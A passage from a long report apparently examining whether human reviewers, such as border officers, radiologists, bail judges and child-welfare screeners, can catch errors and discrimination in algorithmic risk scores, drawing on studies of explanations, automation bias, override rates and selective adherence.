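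*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that simple, transparent models can be as accurate as complex ones. Where that is true, officers face an opaque model because the agency chose it over a transparent one that would have been as accurate.

Even a readable rule doesn't show why an earlier violation deserves three points rather than one. It also takes no account of facts the developers left out, such as a funeral that explains a last-minute ticket. And a traveller who scores five may be innocent even though every point is correct.

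### Do explanations help people spot wrong outputs?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see inside it. In four experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment and others saw one that used eight. Some could read the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. Another group had no model. Everyone who had a model saw practically the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

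People who could read the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, but they were no better at following its predictions when they were right. The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the odd combination, so its price was far too high. People who could read the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

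The likely reason is that the weights distracted them. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the difference almost vanished among them. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. The participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers, but the result is evidence against expecting a readable model to make its errors obvious.

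In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations make a person and an AI more accurate together. Earlier studies had often used an AI that was much better than the participants, so they could improve just by agreeing with it. Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

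On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 percent. When the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced it most, they reached 88 percent, so the explanation added nothing. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On the book reviews, where the AI's mistakes were mostly easy to see, the explanation helped people even when the answer was wrong. Explanations written by a human expert did no better overall, which suggests the quality of the explanations wasn't the main problem.

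Later evidence also suggests this. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Across more than 300 measured effects, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

An average like that can hide tasks on which explanations work. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a program gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that confirms it in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can see that the answer is right. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader learns much less, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

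Fok and Weld collected 29 tests of explanations from published studies. In 24 of them, the explanation didn't allow people to verify the answer, and none of these clearly showed that explanations helped a person and an AI together outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other five, which included mazes and trivia questions, the explanation did allow people to verify the answer, and the pair outperformed both every time. Fok and Weld could already see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, which makes the perfect split less convincing. But all the tests about lending, bail and reoffending are among the 24, as their theory predicts.

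They accept that an explanation can sometimes expose an obvious error, as when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. But they think such cases are rare, because models often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible.

### Newer tests with professionals and with evidence

Most of these participants were not professionals, which leaves open whether trained reviewers get more out of explanations. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran the best recent test of this. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some of them on real financial transactions. Each screen showed the model's score, and usually a chart of Shapley values and a short written list of reasons. The participants then decided whether the case was risky and said how confident they were.

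None of the eight versions of Shapley values reliably improved accuracy compared with showing no explanation. Three made participants more confident, raising the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Participants were much less likely to be right when the model's score was far from the truth, and the professionals were not measurably more accurate than the others. The experiment couldn't show what analysts might learn over months of use, but the work closely resembles that of an officer going through alerts.

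Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave people something closer to what Fok and Weld recommend. Each of their 208 participants saw eight factual claims with an AI's verdict on each, and could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain.

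Participants accepted 73 percent of the correct verdicts. They also accepted 36 percent of the wrong ones, even though the evidence was one click away. The kind of explanation made no significant difference. They reported relying on the documents in 68 percent of their decisions, more than on anything else, and 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim. This fits the view that people want evidence about the answer itself, but it doesn't prove that the documents prevented mistakes, because every group had access to them. The explanations came from a fairly small language model, and a stronger model might write more useful ones.

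Explanations can also make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 participants made parole decisions with an AI's help. Their decisions were significantly fairer when the AI came with charts showing bias in its behaviour, and a larger share of their positive decisions were correct. The charts did not significantly reduce automation bias, and they made the system harder to use. The experiment was small, but its result makes sense because the charts showed how the model treats groups, and people could use that information without knowing whether any single prediction was true.

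The information can also mislead. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override an AI when its explanation highlighted gender instead of facts relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. An officer might still be right to reject an alert that relies on something the law forbids, whether or not the traveller is guilty.

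### The version of the argument that survives

The original argument fails for face matches, forged documents and income figures. An officer who has the time and the records can check these however obscure the model is. For predictions of conduct, a different argument reaches a similar conclusion:

1. An officer can confirm or refute a particular output only with evidence that shows whether it is true.
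2. When a model predicts what someone will do, that evidence doesn't exist yet.
3. The officer therefore cannot confirm or refute the prediction when making the decision.

This argument applies equally to a simple points system, so replacing a complex model with a readable one doesn't solve the problem. Officers still can't tell which predictions are true, but they can improve a decision by correcting false inputs, adding facts that the model lacked and deciding that a risk doesn't justify an intrusion.

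Not being able to follow the model's reasoning does make other parts of the officer's job harder. An officer who can't see which facts mattered may not notice that the model used another woman's customs record or relied on a forbidden ground. The officer also can't tell the traveller what she would need to disprove.

Many border alerts mix both kinds of output. If a model flags the woman flying to Toronto as a likely smuggler partly because her hotel booking looks false, the officer can call the hotel. If the booking is genuine, the officer has one less reason to suspect her, but she could still have contraband in her suitcase.

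## How often do reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

An officer with time and access to records can expose many wrong outputs, but only if they look for them. Automation bias makes people look less. Researchers first described it in aviation, where pilots tended to rely on automated signals instead of seeking out other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) defines the two kinds of mistake that automation bias leads to.

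In an omission error, the system fails to flag a problem and the person misses it too. A traveller with a forged passport might get a low risk score, and the officer, seeing no flag, might not examine the passport. In a commission error, the system flags something wrongly and the person acts on the flag despite contrary evidence, as when an officer sends a flagged traveller to be searched even though her papers and answers are in order. An officer at a land crossing can make both errors, but a targeting officer who opens only flagged files can make only commission errors.

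People can also trust a model too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where there is a correct answer to find, while studies of aversion mostly concern forecasts of what people will do. The same officer might therefore trust face matches too much and reoffending scores too little.

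Calculating a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing which of the model's outputs were wrong. Medicine offers the cleanest experiments because biopsies and years of follow-up show who was ill, and researchers can deliberately mix wrong advice with correct advice.

### What doctors do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They rated each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, and saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

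| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. The least experienced radiologists corrected about one wrong suggestion in five, and even the most experienced corrected fewer than half. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a breast look more suspicious than it was, which is like accepting a false alert.

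*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that these figures don't apply directly to practice. The suggestions were simulated, though the radiologists believed they came from a new product. Mistakes were also frequent, at 12 in 40, so an officer whose model is wrong once in a hundred times would have even less reason to stay alert.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without help. Six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with a commercial AI that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

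In the 14 cancer cases that the AI missed, the specialist readers' median detection rate fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it, an example of omission error. Eye-tracking cameras showed that their eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second in these images when they used the AI than when they worked alone.

The AI's false alarms had the opposite effect. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the 14 healthy cases it had marked when they used the AI, and 21 percent when they didn't. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy breast that six of the ten readers had wrongly marked on their own. The AI put three prompts on the images, with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 percent, and only two readers then marked it. The low scores may have reassured the others. The study was small and had no second unaided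 reading, so we can't tell how much the readers would have changed anyway. But if border officers behave similarly, a risk tool could make them less careful with the travellers it doesn't flag, and an agency that reviews only the tool's alerts wouldn't notice.

Other studies have found smaller effects. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists in a Milan study followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment with radiographic images, participants answered first and then saw the AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points in that case.

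In all these experiments, the AI made occasional mistakes, but a reviewer may also have to notice that a system has broken down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with heart sounds in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. But in the experiment, its suggestions were right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

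The participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who rejected a wrong suggestion was automatically right, and the 58 percent is also the catch rate for the last block. A coin toss would have caught 50 percent. The participants could do better than this, but they often deferred to the AI. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their final results, but the accuracy of their first answers stayed about the same throughout.

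In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned on their own that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The participants' confidence in their own judgement fell sooner than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they had read that it was 96 percent accurate.

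An officer has some advantages over these participants, who could not examine the patient or ask questions. But the AI's performance in the experiment collapsed within 40 cases. If a border model slowly got worse over a year as smugglers changed their routes, each officer would see much weaker signs of the decline.

### Does the pair outperform the model?

A low catch rate might matter less if reviewers still improved decisions overall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. (This is the meta-analysis that found no significant benefit from explanations.) They expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

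People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). When participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, as an officer does when confirming or dismissing an alert, the second figure was −0.27.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Where people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which the AI was equally accurate on three different tasks, and they give the results for two of them.

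| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can hardly tell a fake review from a real one has no good way to spot the AI's mistakes. This is a problem for public bodies, which often buy a model because they expect it to outperform their staff. However, the people in these two tasks had only the same words or pictures as the AI, while an officer can phone the hotel or open the suitcase. What the officer learns this way could make them the better judge of a particular case, even if the model is more accurate on average.

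The experiments may also be too short to show what experienced reviewers can do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. In a typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session and never learned whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a version with such feedback. In those versions, *g* was 0.12, compared with −0.17 in versions without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. When participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers, *g* was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the papers assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap.

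Real jobs vary in how much feedback they provide. A customs officer who searches a suitcase learns within minutes whether the alert was right, but learns nothing about the travellers who went through unsearched. An officer who rates suspects' risk of reoffending may wait years to find out whether a rating was right, or never find out, so even ten years in the job may not teach them to recognise the model's mistakes.

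Reviewers may even learn more from a weaker model. In Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. This effect came from the more experienced recruiters. The finding suggests that reviewers may stop paying attention when a model is very good.

### Matching faces

An officer should be able to check a face match, since both pictures are on the screen. But people are surprisingly bad at matching strangers' faces, even without software to mislead them. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office compare people standing at their desks with photographs that stayed on a screen for up to ten seconds. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else and rejected 6 percent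 of the genuine ones. The photographs were only a few days old, and the "impostors" were the most similar faces in a small group of students, whereas a real impostor would have more people to choose from.

Experience made no measurable difference, although some officers had done the job for more than twenty years. On a standard face-matching test, the officers scored 79 percent, compared with 81 percent for the general population. Individual scores ranged from below 70 percent to 100 percent on tests where guessing would score 50 percent. White and colleagues note that passport officers rarely find out whether a decision was correct, which fits the later evidence on feedback.

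The task becomes harder when software chooses the faces. In a second study, *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) used a system that searches a passport database for people who apply twice under different names. It showed participants the eight faces most similar to the applicant's, and they had to decide whether the applicant was among them. Students were right only 45 percent of the time for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than untrained participants. Seven specialist examiners, who had far more training, scored 20 percentage points higher.

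The low scores make sense because the software has already removed the easy cases. Anyone left on the list looks like the applicant, so a wrong candidate is hard to reject. The applicant's earlier photograph was on half of the test lists, but real lists rarely contain one, so these figures can't be read as error rates for passport applications.

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition on the street between 2016 and 2019. The system compared passers-by with a list of wanted people, and officers in a control room decided whether each match was credible before colleagues stopped anyone. Fussey and Murray observed the last six deployments and followed 42 alerts for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019).

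| What happened to the alert | Number |
|---|---|
| Officers dismissed the match | 16 |
| Officers tried to stop the person but lost them in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was wrong | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was right | 8 |

If all 16 dismissals were correct, officers caught 16 of 30 false alerts, or 53 percent, not counting the four people who got away. The true figure could be lower because nobody checked the identity of the people whose matches officers dismissed. In two other cases, one officer judged a match wrong but a colleague stopped the person, who turned out to be wanted.

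The officers accepted the first seven alerts of the trial, six of which were wrong. They first rejected a match midway through the third observed deployment, when the computer had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. From then on, they caught as many as 16 of 24 false alerts, or 67 percent. Fussey and Murray saw officers grow more confident in their own judgement, but the settings, watchlists and equipment were also changing.

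Officers received conflicting instructions. Briefings told them never to treat an alert as proof of identity, but one also described the technology as "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". At the last deployment, the policy was to intervene when officers in the control room disagreed about a match. At least five times that day, officers on the street used handheld devices to make the decision themselves. Three of those stops were mistakes, and the control room had rejected the match in all three. Fussey and Murray call this tendency a "presumption to intervene".

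The police discovered the remaining false alerts by checking identity documents or fingerprints. These checks worked much better than comparing pictures, but officers had already stopped 14 people because they resembled somebody else. Face recognition software has improved since 2019, which reduces the number of false alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones easier to spot.

In some American cases, the later checks failed as well. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. In 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. In both cases, which The New York Times reported, software suggested the face and the victim then picked it out of a set of photographs. The victim's choice did not independently confirm the match, because the software had selected a face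 that resembled the offender's, and the same resemblance could mislead the victim. In a 2024 settlement over an earlier wrongful arrest, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face match alone or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. These cases show that human checks can fail at every stage, but we don't know how often they do, because nobody counts the false matches that detectives discard.

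### When judges overrule a score

Judges who decide on bail have more authority than a border officer and are less likely to defer to a computer. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant. The judges frequently overrode the recommendation. By law, they had to base their decisions on the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, so it is fair to evaluate them on how well they predicted those outcomes.

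Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and what those defendants go on to do provides an estimate for similar people in jail. The researchers then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge wouldn't look worse merely for being more lenient. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm released the 80 with the lowest scores.

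Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were fairer.

The more and less successful judges used the score's information in much the same way and had similar years of experience. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The less successful judges put too much weight on factors such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for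 a serious violent crime while on release.

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was more favourable to the judge. A team that included the statistician Kosuke Imai and the legal scholar James Greiner randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see a pretrial risk score. Seeing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's cash bail decisions, but following the score alone would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions. The two studies are compatible if the score was better than most judges in one place and worse than the judge in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments.

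The bail study is a reason for caution about the usual defence of human discretion, which is that officers reviewing predictions have information the model lacks. That information helps only if the officers can tell whether it matters.

### The call screeners who saw past a faulty score

The strongest evidence against Green's view that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each call. The tool draws on hundreds of facts from official records, including earlier child-welfare reports, benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. If the score for the risk that a child will be removed from home is 18 or higher, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in",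 and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to leave the case uninvestigated.

A fault in the tool made some database queries return zero instead of the real figure, so a parent with a criminal record, for example, could appear to have none. The tool therefore sometimes displayed the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced, and looked at what the screeners had done. No ethics board would have let them deliberately introduce wrong scores into real abuse cases, but the fault made it possible to study how screeners responded to them.

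Screeners often acted as if they had seen the correct score. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator for almost 60 percent of the calls whose score was too low, but for only about 30 percent of the others. For calls that should have carried the mandatory label, they sent an investigator about equally often whatever score appeared on the screen, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

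The investigators' findings support the screeners' choices. In the same middle band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. The screeners also paid attention to the tool. After it was introduced, the share of the highest-risk calls that were investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. The share of investigations that led to new services for the family also rose, from 18 to 21 percent.

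Screeners did less well with false alerts. When the mandatory label appeared by mistake, they left 43 percent of the cases uninvestigated, even though this required a supervisor's approval. But they also left 34 percent of all cases with that label uninvestigated, so much of their catch rate for false alerts came from a general willingness to disagree with the label, and only a smaller part from recognising which labels were wrong. Below the top band, screeners hardly distinguished scores that were too high from correct ones.

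So the screeners were best at avoiding omission errors, which the British mammogram readers made more often with AI. One likely reason is that the screeners had to decide on every call, whatever its score. Unlike the tool, they had also heard the caller, so a neighbour's description of a hungry child could worry them even when the score was low.

De-Arteaga and colleagues identify several other things that probably helped. Screeners could still open the county's records and see the correct history that the tool had misread, and they had time to do so. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without it. The tool displayed only a score, not the facts behind it. A list of those facts might have revealed the fault, but it might also have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to check the original records.

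Few of the other reviewers had all of this. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had a recording but no patient to examine. The London officers had two pictures and very little time before the person disappeared into the crowd. The bail judges had information of their own, but most still made worse decisions than the algorithm. Access to more evidence seems necessary in many cases, but it isn't enough.

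The kind of mistake probably mattered too. The Allegheny scores were wrong because the tool had used wrong inputs, and a screener could find the right ones in a database. If the inputs had been correct and the model had misjudged a family, a screener couldn't have found the mistake by checking the records. The study counts a score as wrong only if it differs from what the model should have displayed, so it doesn't measure how well screeners recognise the model's ordinary errors.

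The study also can't show which of the screeners' advantages made the difference, because the researchers couldn't remove them one at a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners who have only worked with the tool would do as well. An agency that introduces a model today may have experienced officers to check it, but in fifteen years most of its officers will have learned the job with a score already on the screen.

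### What an override rate can show

Most agencies have no such accident to study, so they usually know only how often officers depart from the model's output. Critics often treat a low figure as proof of rubber-stamping. In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a civil-liberties group, reported in 2015 that employment advisers had changed the algorithm's category in 0.58 percent of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 percent of cases.

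An override rate mixes together how good the model is and how good the reviewers are. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *r* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Very different offices can produce the same number. Suppose that each of three offices reviews 1,000 alerts and dismisses ten.

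| | False alerts among the 1,000 | False alerts dismissed | Correct alerts dismissed | Override rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| Office B | 300 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 3.3% |
| Office C | 300 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% |

Office A has an excellent model and perfect reviewers. Office B's reviewers miss almost everything, and Office C's make matters worse. The evidence of rubber-stamping in Poland therefore comes less from the 0.58 percent figure than from the job centres' heavy caseloads, lack of guidance and managers who forbade changes. The Spanish figure is harder to interpret. Eticas describes officers as having the power to raise the rating, so the remaining 5 percent mostly reflects cases in which they thought the system had underestimated the danger. We can learn little from it about ratings that were too high.

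Officers may also agree with an output for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Her explanation is that judges can blame the recommendation if the defendant commits a crime after release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) describe the same problem in a mathematical model in which the recommendation acts as a default and departing from it carries a penalty. EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. An officer might therefore confirm an alert despite thinking it is wrong, and the override rate would then understate how many mistakes the officer had noticed.

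A high override rate can't prove the review is good, either. The best and worst bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and could be told apart only by their results.

An agency needs cases with known answers to find out whether its officers really check alerts. It could mix 100 old alerts that proved false and 100 that proved correct into the officers' normal work, without marking them. Officers who dismiss 40 of the false alerts and 5 of the correct ones can tell the two apart, while officers who dismiss 10 of each are guessing, although both groups might have a similar override rate in their everyday work. The agency therefore has to compare the two numbers, as the Allegheny figures of 43 and 34 percent show.

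Computer logs can add some of the missing information. They can distinguish an officer who checked an alert and agreed from one who never checked, though they can't show whether the officer reached the right conclusion. If an officer confirms alerts after four seconds without opening the file, the review is a formality even when every alert happens to be right. Agreement reflects the officer's own judgment when the officer has read the file and called the hotel before confirming the alert.

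The agency also has to find out whether officers were right to let people go. A border agency could examine a small random sample of travellers whose alerts officers had dismissed, much as Canada already examines some travellers at random. If it found contraband on them as often as on the travellers officers chose to search, the officers' choices would add nothing to the model's. This would mean searching some people an officer had already judged innocent, so the agency would need a legal basis and would have good reason to keep the sample small.

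## Do reviewers remove discrimination or add to it?

A model can make more mistakes about some groups than others. It might flag 4 percent of innocent travellers from one group and 2 percent from another. Legislators expect human review to help with this too, because freedom from discrimination is a fundamental right. But officers can also discriminate by overruling the model more readily for some people than for others.

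### How a model discriminates without the forbidden data

Developers often remove ethnicity, religion or sex from the data before they train a model. The model can still treat a protected group unequally by using innocent-looking data that stands in for those facts, which is called proxy discrimination. Gerards, writing in Verfassungsblog, mentions the distance from someone's home to the airport, the times when they use their phone and a preference for travelling by bus. Any of these can hint at ethnicity, religion or political affiliation.

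Suppose border officers have searched one ethnic group more often for years, so its violations are overrepresented in the agency's records. Suppose also that most of the group lives in two districts. A model trained on those records gives the two districts a high weight, even though its data doesn't include ethnicity. If the developers then delete home addresses, retraining shifts the weight to the next best substitute for ethnicity, perhaps the travel agency that sold the ticket. Gerards thinks it is difficult to remove every such substitute without making the algorithm useless.

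Kentucky's courts provide a real example of a risk score whose full rule is public. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the twelve questions used to score defendants from 2011 to 2013. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and not having a verified local address for the past year added two. None of the questions concerned race, but *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reports that Black defendants scored 6.4 points on average and white defendants 5.3. Most of the difference came from missed court dates and earlier convictions for felonies or violent crimes.

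Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, warn that the number of earlier convictions in those records is likely to reflect unequal policing and prosecution as much as actual crime. A judge can confirm that a conviction is genuine, but can't tell from the court file whether people in another neighbourhood did the same thing without being caught.

Discrimination can also enter through the choice of what to predict. Albright describes a health-care algorithm that referred Black patients to extra care less often than equally ill white patients. The algorithm used past spending to measure need, and the health system had spent less on Black patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues exposed this in 2019, the company behind the algorithm replied that its recommendation was only one of many things doctors would consider. This is the usual appeal to human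 oversight, and it works only if the doctors notice the pattern.

### A pattern that no single case contains

An officer reviewing one alert has almost no chance of noticing that a model discriminates. If a model flags 4 percent of innocent travellers from group A and 2 percent from group B, and 10,000 innocent people from each group cross the border, it produces 400 false alerts about group A and 200 about group B. An officer who handles 30 of these false alerts will see about 20 people from group A and 10 from group B.

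Even if the officer counts them, he or she can't tell from the figures whether the model discriminates. If twice as many people from group A had crossed the border, an even-handed model would have produced the same 20 and 10. The officer would need to know how many innocent people from each group passed through without an alert, but sees only the people who were flagged. Each of the 30 files may also contain a plausible reason for suspicion, such as a late booking or an unusual route.

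The officer can still catch discrimination that is visible in a single file, such as an explanation that lists the traveller's religion as a reason for the alert. The officer can miss the same effect when it comes through proxies, because these are facts that the officer has no reason to question.

### Following the advice that fits

Reviewers also have their own beliefs about groups, and they can follow a model's output more readily when it fits those beliefs. This is called selective adherence. An officer who distrusts young men from one country may accept every alert about them but look for an innocent explanation when the model flags a retired couple. The officer's overall override rate could still look normal.

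The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in the Netherlands. Their participants judged teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Both groups followed the prediction about equally, so the researchers found no automation bias. However, this comparison would not show whether people trusted both kinds of advice too much.

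In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with civil servants and did not find selective adherence. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which had recently come to light, authorities relying partly on an algorithm had wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters, often parents from immigrant families. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had no sample of civil servants from before the scandal to compare. The experiments therefore show that selective adherence can happen among the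 public, but not how common it is among officials.

Dutch police officers did show a related habit in *Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), which gave them recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who rely on intuition this way could correct a faulty system if their intuition is good, but they would also keep any prejudice they have, however fair the system is.

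### When the advice itself discriminates

The Joint Research Centre's experiment with hiring and lending professionals, mentioned at the start, compared fair and discriminatory advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In the first stage, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as the applicants. They spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and they also played a game in which they received a loan, tripled it and decided how much to pay back.

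The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The "fair" models used only age, education, income and an interview score.

1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the people they chose had done well. Roughly a third worked without a model, a third had a fair model and a third had a generic one. The researchers told those with a model which kind they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

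The warning made no visible difference. Participants followed both kinds of advice equally often, which was not very often: they chose the applicant with the much better grade only about 55 percent of the time, when tossing a coin would have given 50. Their choices were hardly better than without a model. The fuller report, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, gives the figures for hiring. Participants picked people who solved 59.1 sums on average when they worked alone and 59.9 when they had the generic model. If they had simply followed it, the average would have been 64.8. (The researchers kept no separate group of applicants for testing, so the models may look better here than they would with new people.)

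Yet this weak influence changed how the groups fared. Working alone, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic model it became a preference for men. The generic model also pushed choices against Italians. The fair model did not change German participants' preference for Germans. The researchers could detect these shifts across almost 17,000 choices, but no participant could have spotted them in just twelve.

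The experiment offers only mixed support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. But they found that participants' stated preferences for one gender or nationality influenced choices about equally with either model or no model. So the models did not strengthen participants' own biases, which persisted whether or not the model added another.

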